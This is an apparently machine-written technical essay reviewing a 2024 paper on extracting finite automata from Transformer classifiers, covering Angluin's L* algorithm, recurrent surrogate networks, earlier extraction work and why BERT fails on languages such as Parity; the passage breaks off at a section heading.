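# Yihao Zhang, Zeming Wei and Meng Sun on extracting automata from Transformers

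## Finite automata and how they are learned from a neural network

Automata extraction means building a small state machine that gives the same answers as a trained neural network. Researchers have done this with recurrent networks since the early 1990s. In June 2024, Yihao Zhang, Zeming Wei and Meng Sun of Peking University posted *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, which extends the idea to the Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. They trained Transformers to sort strings of symbols into two classes by a formal rule, then tried to extract from each network a state machine small enough to draw on paper.

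A reader cannot tell from a network's weights which strings it will accept, and testing it on examples can miss errors. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a recurrent network on a pattern for simple email addresses until it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their extraction procedure found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Such errors are easier to see in an automaton with three or four states, because anyone can trace its answer to any string. How much the automaton reveals about the network depends on how closely the two agree.

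### Automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state, and otherwise rejects it. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, also use an extended transition function, δ̂, which takes a state and a string and gives the state reached after reading the string, so the DFA accepts a string s exactly when δ̂(q₀, s) is in F.

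In this theory, a language is any set of strings. It is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it. The language of balanced brackets with unlimited depth is not regular, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count arbitrarily many open brackets.

If adding the same suffix to two strings can give one result that is in the language and one that is not, a DFA for that language must reach different states after reading the two strings. The smallest such DFA has one state for each group of strings that no suffix separates in this way.

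### Learning a DFA with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 finds this smallest DFA from two kinds of query. A membership query takes a string and returns whether it belongs to the language. An equivalence query takes a proposed DFA and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string that the DFA labels wrongly. Because L* can choose its queries, it needs only time polynomial in the number of states, whereas finding the smallest DFA for a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, as Adriaensen and Maene point out.

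Suppose the language is the binary numbers divisible by 4, with the empty string ε counted as zero. L* fills in a table whose rows are strings that lead to states, plus their one-symbol extensions, and whose columns are suffixes. Each entry records whether the row's string followed by the column's suffix is in the language. L* starts with ε as the only state string and the only suffix. The extension 0 is in the language, so its row matches that of ε. The extension 1 is not, so L* makes it a second state and queries its extensions, 10 and 11 (the numbers 2 and 3).

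| Row | Kind | Suffix ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | state | yes |
| 1 | state | no |
| 0 | extension | yes |
| 10 | extension | no |
| 11 | extension | no |

Every extension now matches a state, so the table defines a DFA. It has two states. The start state is accepting and loops on 0, while a 1 leads to a rejecting state that the DFA never leaves. The DFA therefore accepts only strings of zeros. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 100, which is binary for 4.

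In the proposed machine, 1 and 10 lead to the same state. Appending 0 to each gives 10 and 100, which are binary for 2 and 4. Only 4 is divisible by 4, so the suffix 0 distinguishes 1 from 10, and L* adds it as a column. The row for 10 then matches neither existing state, so 10 becomes a third state, with extensions 100 and 101.

| Row | Kind | Suffix ε | Suffix 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | state | yes | yes |
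| 1 | state | no | no |
| 10 | state | no | yes |
| 0 | extension | yes | yes |
| 11 | extension | no | no |
| 100 | extension | yes | yes |
| 101 | extension | no | no |

Reading the transitions off the table gives the finished machine:

| State | Numbers it stands for | Accepts? | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | divisible by 4 | yes | ε | 1 |
| 1 | odd | no | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | remainder 2 | no | ε | 1 |

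Three states are enough, although the usual textbook answer has four, one per remainder. Remainders 1 and 3 can share a state because no suffix separates them. In *Minimal DFAs for Testing Divisibility*, Alexeev proves a formula for all bases and divisors, which confirms that three is the minimum.

In an appendix to the 2017 preprint of their paper, Weiss and colleagues describe the variant that adds a suffix as a column. Angluin's original algorithm, which the course handout *Learning Automata* (2024) reproduces, adds all prefixes of the counterexample as rows. The rows for 1 and 10 are then identical, but the rows for their extensions by 0 differ, so the algorithm adds the same column and reaches the same three states.

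An equivalence query returns only yes or no, but evaluating imperfect networks requires a graded measure. The consistency rate, C, is the share of test strings on which two classifiers give the same label. If L is the true language, T the Transformer and A the extracted DFA, then C(L, T) is the network's accuracy and C(T, A) is the automaton's faithfulness to the network.

The choice of test strings can change C a lot. On the 15 binary strings of length 0 to 3, the faulty two-state machine disagrees with divisibility by 4 only on 100, so C is 14/15, or 93%. Of the 1,024 strings of length 10, 256 are divisible by 4 and the machine accepts only one of them, so C falls to 75%. A machine that rejects every string would score almost the same on these.

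### The test languages

Most of the languages in the 2024 experiments are old benchmarks for this kind of work. A star means zero or more repetitions.

| Language | Strings it contains | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 1* | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | (10)* | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
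| Tomita 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 |
| Parity | an even number of 1s | 2 |
| Mod n | binary numbers divisible by n | x + m, where n = 2ᵐx and x is odd |
| (aa)* | an even number of a's, with no other symbol in the alphabet | 2 |
| (abab)* | repetitions of abab | 5 |
| Dₙ | D₀ is the empty string; Dₙ = (0 Dₙ₋₁ 1)* | n + 2 |

The worked example above is Mod 4. Dₙ is the set of balanced bracket strings nested at most n deep, with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one.

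Papers sometimes define the same language differently, which matters when comparing their results. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) say in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* that in Tomita 3 an even number of 0s always follows an odd number of consecutive 1s. On a natural reading, this admits 100110, where 00 follows the single 1. The regular expression in Weiss and colleagues' paper excludes that string because an odd run of 0s comes later. Adriaensen and Maene define parity as the strings with an odd number of 1s rather than an even number, which swaps the accepting and rejecting states.

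A language can be hard for a Transformer even if a small automaton recognises it. Parity, for example, needs only two states. It is a periodic language, meaning that membership depends on a count modulo some number. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) describes Parity as in some sense the simplest such language, and argues that if Transformers cannot compute it, they can recognise almost no other periodic regular language. Bhattamishra and colleagues found in experiments that Transformers did poorly on languages with periodicity or modular counting, whereas LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, handled them well.

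### Recurrent networks and encoder-only Transformers

A recurrent network is built much like a DFA. It holds a state vector h and updates it at each symbol x with a fixed function, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). After the last symbol, a second function maps the final vector to "accept" or "reject". The function g corresponds to the DFA's transition function δ, but the network's states are real vectors, and there may be infinitely many of them.

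An encoder-only Transformer processes the whole string at once. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the design of BERT, the best-known example. A classification token, [CLS], comes before the string, and every token becomes a vector. In each layer, attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mix of the vectors at all positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The classifier takes only the last-layer vector at [CLS] as input.

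The [CLS] vector has to represent the entire string, and it may leave out information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that this vector lacks.

Attention by itself ignores the order of its input, and Bhattamishra and colleagues note that a Transformer without position information does too. It would therefore give 100 and 001 the same label, although only 100 is divisible by 4. Position embeddings, vectors that encode each token's place in the string, remove this problem.

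A Transformer has no step from one state to the next. To go from the string 10 to 100, one runs the network again on the longer string, and the vectors at the first two symbols may change because they now attend to the third. Adriaensen and Maene describe the forward pass as a counterpart of δ̂, the function from a whole string to a state, with no recurrent connections to correspond to δ. To supply the missing step, Zhang, Wei and Sun trained a recurrent substitute, which they call a deterministic continuous state automaton.

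### Running L* on a recurrent network

Membership queries are easy to answer with a neural network, by running the string through it and recording the label. Equivalence queries are hard because no one can compare a DFA with a network on infinitely many strings. For these queries, Weiss and colleagues replaced the network with a finite approximation. They divided its state space into cells, treated each cell as a state, and took the transitions out of each cell from a single sample vector inside it. The procedure begins with one cell that covers the whole space.

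To check a DFA that L* has proposed, the procedure explores the DFA and the cells in parallel, shortest strings first, and can find two kinds of conflict. One is a string that the DFA and the network label differently, which the procedure returns to L* as a counterexample. The other is a cell that corresponds to two different DFA states.

Suppose the correct three-state machine for Mod 4 is being tested, and the network's vectors after 1 and after 10 lie in the same cell. The DFA puts these strings in different states because it classifies them differently once 0 is appended. So the procedure runs 10 and 100 through the network. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either, L* gets a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the network also distinguishes 1 from 10, and the cell is too coarse. A support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between groups of points, then splits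 the cell in two, and the exploration starts again.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network has labelled it, but a DFA that passes the check may still be wrong. Suppose the DFA under test is instead the two-state machine for strings of zeros, and the vectors after 1, 10 and 11 all fall in one rejecting cell. The exploration continues only from the first vector sampled in that cell, the one after 1, so it never reaches 100, finds no conflict and accepts a faulty DFA. Weiss and colleagues reduced this risk by supplying one accepted and one rejected string at the start and by making the first split much finer than the later ones, but they did not guarantee that the DFA is equivalent to the network.

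In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (extended Version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) report that their method recovered each of the seven Tomita languages in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random languages whose smallest DFAs had five or ten states, and in 36 cases the extraction reached equivalence within 30 seconds on exactly the target language. L* does not tolerate noise, so when a network has learned its language badly, the DFA grows with every irregularity until time runs out. They treat such an outsized DFA as a sign that the network missed the intended rule.

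Random sampling is the simpler substitute for an equivalence query and requires no access to the network's internals. If a DFA disagrees with the network on more than 1% of strings, the chance that 299 independent random strings reveal no disagreement is below 5%. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use sampling with this type of guarantee to learn grammars for nested structures, and their algorithm applies unchanged to Transformers.

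Random sampling is poor at finding rare strings. On two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, L* produced automata that were correct up to nesting depth 8 when it used Weiss and colleagues' cells, but with random sampling it reached only depth 2 for one network and 3 for the other in the same 400 seconds.

### Clustering instead of queries

An older family of methods does not use queries. These methods run a set of strings through the network, record the state vectors, group similar vectors into clusters and treat each cluster as a state of the automaton. They derive the transitions by counting how often each symbol leads from one cluster to another. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this approach passive and the L* approach active. Their passive method, which merges states whose recorded vectors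 point in similar directions, reproduced all seven Tomita networks without error in their tests, so the choice between passive and active methods may matter little on easy languages.

Both families can divide up the state space, so they are easy to confuse. Weiss (2021), in an overview of the field, has separate entries for quantisation (dividing the state space into cells), L*, and L* combined with iterative quantisation. The clustering methods fix the division beforehand and use its cells as the states of the automaton. Weiss and colleagues' method builds the automaton with L* and uses the cells only to find counterexamples.

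A fixed division of the state space cannot be corrected later, so it has to be right from the start. Weiss and colleagues tried k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with up to 100 clusters on the parentheses networks, and it did not get any nesting depth right. Cutting every dimension of the state vector in two also failed on their random languages. Extraction did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

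Clustering has an advantage when the network's output is graded, because transition counts convert directly into probabilities or weights. Wei's earlier work used clustering to extract weighted automata from recurrent networks. For the 2024 paper, Zhang, Wei and Sun instead chose L* and the procedure of Weiss and colleagues.

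## How the method turns a Transformer into an automaton

Because a Transformer has no step from one state to the next, Zhang, Wei and Sun train a recurrent network to imitate it, then extract the DFA from that network.

### The missing transition rule

Let h(s) be the Transformer's representation of a string s, which is its last-layer vector at [CLS]. A transition rule would be a fixed function g such that h(sx) = g(h(s), x) for every string s and symbol x. It can exist only if any two strings with the same representation still share one after the same symbol is appended to both. Neither the architecture nor the training guarantees this.

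The rule can fail on Mod 4, the language of binary numbers divisible by 4. The strings 1 and 10 are both outside the language, so a Transformer that learns only from accept and reject labels can give them the same vector without making a mistake. Appending 0 to each gives 10, which is outside the language, and 100, which is inside it, so these two need different vectors. No function g can produce both vectors from the same starting vector and the same symbol. A recurrent network cannot give 1 and 10 the same vector without making a mistake, because its vectors after 10 and 100 would then be equal too, and it would mislabel one of them.

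In practice, two strings rarely have exactly the same vector. If all the vectors differ, g exists as a lookup table from each string's vector to the next. But it may map two almost identical vectors to very different ones, and a small network would have trouble learning such a function.

Zhang, Wei and Sun call this problem non-determinism. In automata theory, a machine is nondeterministic if a state and a symbol allow more than one next state. A Transformer looks nondeterministic to someone who knows only the current vector and the next symbol, because the next vector depends on the whole string and the current vector may not contain all the relevant information about that string. The trained Transformer is itself deterministic when dropout (the random switching-off of units) is disabled, since the same string always gives the same vector and label.

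### Training the surrogate

The imitation is a deterministic continuous state automaton (DCSA), in practice a recurrent network. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the Transformer T on strings labelled as inside or outside the language.
2. Train a DCSA, the surrogate D, to imitate T. Its classifier layer is a frozen copy of the Transformer's.
3. Run the method of Weiss and colleagues on D to obtain the DFA, A.

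The second step alternates between two losses. One is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's prediction and the Transformer's label, T(s):

L_D(s) = −log p_D(T(s) | s)

Here p_D is the probability that the surrogate assigns to that label. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 0.69 when it is 0.5. The surrogate is trained on the Transformer's labels rather than the true ones, so it also learns the Transformer's mistakes. This is necessary for the DFA to describe the network and not just the language.

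The other loss is the L1 distance between the two representations, which adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates:

L_Rep(s) = Σᵢ |h_D,ᵢ(s) − h_T,ᵢ(s)|

This comparison is meaningful because D and the Transformer share the frozen classifier, so if D reproduced the Transformer's vector for a string exactly, it would get the same label. But a small error can put the vector on the wrong side of the boundary between accepting and rejecting, and L_D penalises that directly.

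The two losses can also conflict. Suppose the Transformer gives 1 and 10 nearly the same vector in the Mod 4 example. A surrogate that copied both vectors closely would have trouble labelling 10 and 100 differently, because it would reach them by reading a 0 from nearly the same vector. Some of the remaining distance between the representations may therefore come from the missing transition rule, and more training would not remove that part.

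Zhang, Wei and Sun used 32-dimensional vectors and about 1,000 strings for each language, and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. By comparison, there are 1,023 binary strings of length nine or less.

The method needs access to the Transformer's internals, since L_Rep uses its internal vectors and the surrogate contains a copy of its classifier layer. It would not work as described on a model that returns only labels. Zhang, Wei and Sun nevertheless call the Transformer a black box in their abstract, a term that usually means a system one can query but not look inside.

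In the last step, L* puts its questions to the surrogate. A counterexample is therefore a string that A and D label differently, and the Transformer may side with either. Errors from the two stages can add up. On any fixed set of test strings, A and T can disagree only where A disagrees with D or D disagrees with T, so

1 − C(T, A) ≤ (1 − C(T, D)) + (1 − C(D, A)).

If the surrogate matches the Transformer on 98% of the strings and the DFA matches the surrogate on 99% of them, the DFA matches the Transformer on at least 97%. Even a DFA that matches the surrogate perfectly will describe the Transformer poorly if the surrogate does, so anyone using the method should measure C(T, D) separately.

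### What matching the representations adds

Zhang, Wei and Sun also ran the procedure without L_Rep to find out whether it helps. The table gives C(T, A), the DFA's faithfulness to the Transformer.

| Language | With L_Rep | Without L_Rep |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 0.9731 | 0.9260 |
| Tomita 6 | 0.7603 | 0.5104 |
| D₂ | 0.9899 | 0.9377 |
| D₄ | 0.9536 | 0.8965 |

Agreement is higher with L_Rep on all four languages. The gain is about five percentage points on Tomita 3, D₂ and D₄, which is large given how little room there was to improve. Disagreement falls from 7.4% to 2.7% on Tomita 3 and from 6.2% to 1.0% on D₂. The largest gain is on Tomita 6, where membership depends on a count modulo 3. There, agreement between the DFA and the Transformer is roughly at chance level (50%) without L_Rep, and the two still disagree on almost a quarter of the strings when it is used.

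Zhang, Wei and Sun also measured the distance between the representations. On Tomita 3 the mean L1 distance was 1.586 with L_Rep and 41.825 without it, or about 0.05 and 1.3 for each of the 32 coordinates. The gap confirms that training with L_Rep brought the representations closer together, but it is weak evidence of the DFA's quality. The agreement scores are better evidence, because a linear classifier with two outputs depends on only one direction in the 32-dimensional space, so two networks can agree on every label while their vectors differ widely in the other 31.

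A likely reason for the improvement is that a label gives at most one bit about a string, whereas a representation gives 32 numbers. With only about 1,000 strings, many different recurrent networks fit the labels, and the representations help to pick out one that also behaves like the Transformer on other strings.

### Extraction without a surrogate

In the September 2025 revision of their paper, Adriaensen and Maene argue that the surrogate network is redundant and that the procedure aligns the DFA with it instead of with the Transformer. Their own method works on the Transformer directly.

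The method relies on the fact that the procedure of Weiss and colleagues examines only vectors that come from known strings, and so never has to find the successor of an arbitrary vector. To follow the symbol x from the string s, one can run the Transformer on sx and see where the new vector lies, using the generalised transition function δ̂ in place of δ. Running the Transformer again takes little computation for short strings and small networks.

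It must be possible to divide the vectors into cells that are each entirely accepting or entirely rejecting. Adriaensen and Maene use the final activations after layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to the same length. The output layer computes its answer from these activations alone, so they can be divided this way.

Zhang, Wei and Sun also let the entries in the L* table be any output symbol, not just yes or no. The result is a Moore machine, a finite automaton in which every state has an output. A DFA is a Moore machine whose only outputs are "accept" and "reject".

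Zhang, Wei and Sun tested the method on one-layer Transformers trained on strings of length 32 and tested on strings of length 100, with three random seeds for each of seven languages. Extraction recovered the target machine (the smallest correct one) in 19 of 21 runs. It succeeded in every run for five of the languages, and in two of three runs for Parity and for First, the language of strings that begin with 1. In the remaining run for each of these two, it ran out of time and returned a large automaton.

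In one experiment in their 2024 workshop version, Zhang, Wei and Sun trained Transformers only on valid strings to predict which symbols could come next. On D₁, which is (01)*, the networks classified every random string of about 100 symbols correctly as a whole, but their predictions at individual positions were mostly wrong, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.045. The reason can be seen in the extracted machine, which has two states where the target has three. It lacks the rejecting state for strings that have already gone wrong, which the networks had never seen in training. The networks detected the first invalid symbol, which was enough to reject the string, but made later predictions as if it had not occurred. At the same length, the two-state machine predicted the networks' outputs with an F1 score of 1.000.

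But extraction can recover the target machine even when the network has not learned the language. In the same experiment, the three Parity networks judged only 49% of random strings of about 100 symbols correctly, yet extraction returned the correct two-state machine for two of them. On the language of even-length strings, the extracted machine matched the networks perfectly at about 10 symbols, but its F1 score fell to 0.882 at about 100 and 0.785 at about 1,000. L* builds its machine from short strings, on which these networks are usually right, and the procedure stops when it finds no conflict. A user should therefore check that the automaton and the network agree at every length that matters, whichever method produced the automaton.

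Zhang, Wei and Sun justify the surrogate by arguing that extraction methods for recurrent networks need a transition rule, which a Transformer lacks. The direct method, however, uses L* and the search for counterexamples without one. The surrogate may still have an advantage when a network has learned from accept and reject labels alone. In another of the workshop experiments, Adriaensen and Maene trained their networks to predict the target machine's state after every symbol, which directly rewards distinguishing the states. Extraction failed only for one Parity network and two D₂ networks. Adriaensen and Maene left training on plain membership for future work and expected that it might be harder, because the labels do not distinguish one accepting state from another.

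Zhang, Wei and Sun train their Transformers on plain membership. If a Transformer gives 1 and 10 almost the same vector, L* can still separate the two strings by appending 0 to each and querying the labels. The search for counterexamples works less well, because it tries to split the cell that contains both vectors and there may be no useful boundary between them. A recurrent surrogate has to keep the two vectors apart to label the longer strings correctly, so its cells may guide the search better.

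These experiments do not show which approach is better, because they used different networks, training tasks and, mostly, different languages. The two approaches could also be combined by using the surrogate only to suggest counterexamples, while the Transformer answers the membership queries and is used to check each suggestion. A poor surrogate would then miss counterexamples, but it could not put false labels into the L* table.

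### Earlier extractions from Transformers

Zhang, Wei and Sun present their method as the first to extract automata from Transformers. They posted the paper on 8 June 2024. More than a year earlier, in March and April 2023, the TAYSIR competition had asked participants to extract simple models from trained networks, and some of those networks were Transformers. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, describe the 21 networks in its two tracks. Nineteen were recurrent. The two Transformers were both variants of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

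| | Network 1.7 | Network 2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | accept or reject a string | give probabilities for natural-language text |
| Number of symbols | 64 | 33 |
| Layers | 1 | 8 |
| Vector dimension | 12 | 256 |
| States in the winners' automaton | 2 | 1,412 |
| States in the runners-up's automaton | 2 | 218 |

*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023), by the winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, treats every network as a black box. It uses L* and a related algorithm, and replaces the equivalence query with test strings. For network 2.10, whose outputs are numbers, the team sorted the outputs into 20 intervals and learned a Moore machine in which each state predicts an interval. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (2023), by the runners-up, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, uses random sampling for the equivalence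 query. Both teams' automata for network 1.7 agreed with it on the whole test set.

Network 1.7 is the closer precedent because it classified strings from the vector at its classification token, as the Transformers in the 2024 paper do. It was also a very easy case. Mayr and colleagues needed only 129 membership queries, exactly the number L* takes to fill a two-state table over 64 symbols: one for the empty string, 64 for the one-symbol strings and 64 for the extensions of the second state. L* apparently built the automaton without querying any string longer than two symbols.

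That automaton cannot recognize the language the network was meant to learn. The language comes from *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark of 1,800 artificial languages, and belongs to a class in which a string is valid if it avoids certain forbidden substrings. The longest forbidden substring here has four symbols. Once a string contains a forbidden substring, it stays invalid whatever follows, so a two-state DFA must use one state to reject permanently. With only one other state, it cannot keep track of earlier symbols, so it can forbid only single symbols. Yet the network scored 1.0 against the true labels on the test set, and the two-state automaton matched the network without error. A rule much simpler than the intended one must therefore give the right answer on practically all the test strings.

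Network 2.10 was harder. By the organisers' measure, the winners had a squared error about 28% below the competition's baseline method, and the runners-up about 8% below. An automaton with 1,412 states is also far too large to draw or read.

Finite-state models of large language models also predate the 2024 paper. In *LUNA* (2023), Song, Xie and colleagues grouped the internal vectors of Llama-type models into states and built Markov chains from them, which are state machines with probabilities on their transitions. They used the chains to detect abnormal behaviour, such as responses to adversarial attacks, and did not try to reproduce a classifier's decisions with a DFA.

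The paper's broad claim to be first is wrong, because two teams had already extracted a DFA from a Transformer classifier in 2023. But they studied a single small network with almost trivial behaviour, and they did not use its internal vectors. Their reports contain nothing like the paper's recurrent surrogate, which learns from the Transformer's representations, or its study of sixteen regular languages.

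The *Transformers+RNN* archive on the TAYSIR competition's website includes the datasets and several more Transformers that the organisers trained on them but did not use. Researchers could compare surrogate, direct and black-box extraction by running all three on the same networks.

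## What the extracted automata show, and how far to trust them

In their main experiment, Zhang, Wei and Sun trained BERT on each of the sixteen languages and used a plain recurrent network as the surrogate. Each language had roughly 1,000 random strings, about half of which belonged to the language. In the table, C(L, T) is BERT's accuracy, C(T, D) is the surrogate's agreement with BERT, and C(T, A) is the extracted DFA's agreement with BERT.

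| Language | C(L, T) | C(T, D) | C(T, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (aa)\*, (abab)\*, Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7, Mod 2, Mod 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| D₂ | 0.9824 | 0.9899 | 0.9899 |
| D₄ | 0.9557 | 0.9557 | 0.9536 |
| Tomita 3 | 0.9217 | 0.8995 | 0.9731 |
| Tomita 5 | 0.5313 | 0.7791 | 0.7569 |
| Mod 5 | 0.5144 | 0.7033 | 0.7217 |
| Tomita 6 | 0.5017 | 0.5291 | 0.7603 |
| Parity | 0.5013 | 0.4994 | 0.9963 |
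| Mod 3 | 0.4783 | 0.6534 | 0.6911 |

BERT made no errors on eight languages, and the surrogate and the DFA agreed with it completely on those. It was 92% to 98% accurate on D₂, D₄ and Tomita 3, and did about as well as guessing on the remaining five. Zhang, Wei and Sun call these five languages unlearnable and the other eleven learnable.

Zhang, Wei and Sun do not state how long the strings were, how they split the data into training and test sets, or whether they repeated any run. These omissions make even the perfect scores hard to interpret. The language (abab)\* has only one string of each length divisible by 4, so 500 different members would include one at least 1,996 symbols long, and BERT's standard configuration takes at most 512 tokens. The accepted half of the data must therefore contain many copies of the same strings. A random split would put copies in both sets, so BERT could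 get those test strings right by recalling them from training.

Zhang, Wei and Sun also tried two other recurrent surrogates (LSTM and GRU) and two BERT variants (ALBERT and DistilBERT) on four of the languages. The values are again C(T, A).

| Transformer | Surrogate | Tomita 1 and 7 | Tomita 3 | Tomita 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | plain RNN | 1.0000 | 0.9731 | 0.7569 |
| BERT | LSTM | 1.0000 | 0.9305 | 0.7539 |
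| BERT | GRU | 1.0000 | 0.9517 | 0.6813 |
| ALBERT | plain RNN | 1.0000 | 0.8887 | 0.7291 |
| DistilBERT | plain RNN | 1.0000 | 0.8731 | 0.6569 |

Zhang, Wei and Sun conclude that the method is stable, because the scores for each language vary by less than 0.1. That range leaves out the original combination of BERT and a plain recurrent network, which scored highest on both of the harder languages. Including it widens the range to 0.1 for each of those two languages. On Tomita 3, the DFA's disagreement with the network is 2.7% in the best case and 12.7% in the worst. They give neither C(L, T) nor C(T, D) for ALBERT and DistilBERT, so it is unclear whether these models learned the language less well or were harder to imitate.

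### Why BERT learned some languages and not others

Whether a binary number is divisible by 2 depends only on its last bit, and whether it is divisible by 4 depends only on its last two. BERT can learn both rules by attending to the end of the string. Divisibility by 3 or 5 depends on every bit, because flipping any bit changes the number by a power of 2, which is never a multiple of 3 or 5. Parity, Tomita 5 and Tomita 6 also require a count over the whole string, modulo 2 or 3.

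Hahn's proof in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* explains why such counts are hard on long strings. With soft attention, which BERT uses, changing one of n input symbols moves the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. On long enough strings, the network therefore cannot confidently give different answers to two strings that differ in one bit, but Parity requires different answers for them. A footnote extends the limitation to every regular language outside AC⁰, the class of problems that Boolean circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve.

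Of the sixteen languages, the eleven in AC⁰ are learnable and the other five are not. The learnable ones include (aa)\*, (abab)\* and Tomita 3, which also have a period, but it concerns lengths and positions rather than the number of times a symbol occurs.

The match is exact, but AC⁰ probably doesn't explain the failures. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small Transformers on Parity with eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, few enough for a network to store every answer. Yet even with 65,536 training examples, five runs reached just 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on strings they had trained on. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is training rather than what the architecture can express. Their Transformers also learned Majority, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s, which is outside AC⁰.

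They consider average sensitivity a better explanation for Parity. This is the expected number of bits in a random string that would change the label if flipped. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that if it grows in proportion to the length of the string, any solution is a sharp, isolated minimum of the training loss. For strings of length 30, the definitions of the languages give these values:

| Language | Average sensitivity at length 30 | BERT's accuracy |
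|---|---|---|
| Parity | 30 | 0.5013 |
| Tomita 5 | 30 | 0.5313 |
| Tomita 6 | about 20 | 0.5017 |
| Mod 3 | about 20 | 0.4783 |
| Mod 5 | about 12 | 0.5144 |
| Mod 4 | 1 | 1.0000 |
| Mod 2 | 1 | 1.0000 |

Whether a language counts as "unlearnable" also depends on the training task. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers to predict which symbols may come next at every position, and counted a string as correct only if every prediction was right. By this strict measure, their Transformers scored 88.8% on Tomita 6 at training lengths but zero on longer strings. BERT did no better than chance on the same language. One likely reason is that BERT got a single label per string, whereas next-symbol prediction gives feedback at every step. Altabaa and colleagues saw a similar effect on a graph task, which their Transformers learned only when the training labels covered every edge.

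The choice of strings also matters. Tomita 5 contains only strings of even length. If the non-members were random strings of random length, about two thirds of them would have odd length, and a classifier that accepted every even-length string would be about 83% accurate. BERT learned this rule on (aa)\*, yet reached only 53% on Tomita 5. Either most of the non-members also had even length, or BERT failed to learn a simple rule that would have raised its accuracy.

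High accuracy at one range of lengths is weak evidence of accuracy on longer strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues' Transformers scored 100% on (aa)\* within the training lengths and 0% beyond them. When the position embeddings were trainable, as BERT's are, the learned values closely resembled a wave with period two. Such embeddings mark each position as odd or even, but the model has none for positions beyond the training range.

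Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, trained GPT-2 models without position embeddings on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 regular languages, then tested them on strings of up to 500. The models generalised to the longer strings on the languages in C-RASP, a formal programming language based on counting, and failed on the others. C-RASP excludes Parity, (aa)\* and the set of strings that end in a given symbol, which is essentially Mod 2. BERT's perfect scores on Mod 2 and (aa)\* are consistent with this, because absolute position embeddings change which languages a Transformer can generalise on.

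In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), Transformers kept at least 96.8% accuracy on longer strings in a set of majority tasks, but did not generalise on a version of Parity that capped the number of symbols to count. Counting itself therefore does not explain the failure on Parity.

### A baseline for the agreement scores

For the unlearnable languages, Zhang, Wei and Sun compare C(T, A) with 1/2, the score of random guessing, and take values above 1/2 as evidence that the DFA has captured part of what the network learned. But they balanced the data by the true labels, so BERT may accept more or less than half of the strings. If it accepts a share p, a one-state DFA can match it on max(p, 1 − p) of the strings by always giving BERT's more common answer.

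On Tomita 6, the extracted DFA's agreement with BERT, C(T, A), is 0.7603. If BERT accepted 76% of the strings, a DFA that accepts everything would score 0.76, and the extracted DFA would beat it by less than one string in 1,000. Zhang, Wei and Sun do not report the fraction of strings BERT accepts, and it can't be worked out from BERT's accuracy. On a balanced dataset, a network that accepts 76% of both members and non-members is right half the time, and so is one that accepts 50% of both.

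Altabaa and colleagues correct for this kind of problem with a normalised accuracy, (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the score and b the baseline. It is 0 for a classifier no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. Applied to Tomita 6, it gives very different results depending on p:

| Share of strings BERT accepts | Score of a one-state DFA | Normalised score of the extracted DFA |
|---|---|---|
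| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.001 |

The scores for Tomita 5, Mod 3 and Mod 5 have the same weakness, but those for the learnable languages do not, because an accurate network accepts about half of a balanced dataset. The difference between p and 1/2 is at most the network's error rate, 1 − C(L, T). For Tomita 3, p is therefore between 0.42 and 0.58, so a one-state DFA could score at most 0.58, while the extracted DFA scored 0.9731.

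### Parity, Tomita 3 and D₄

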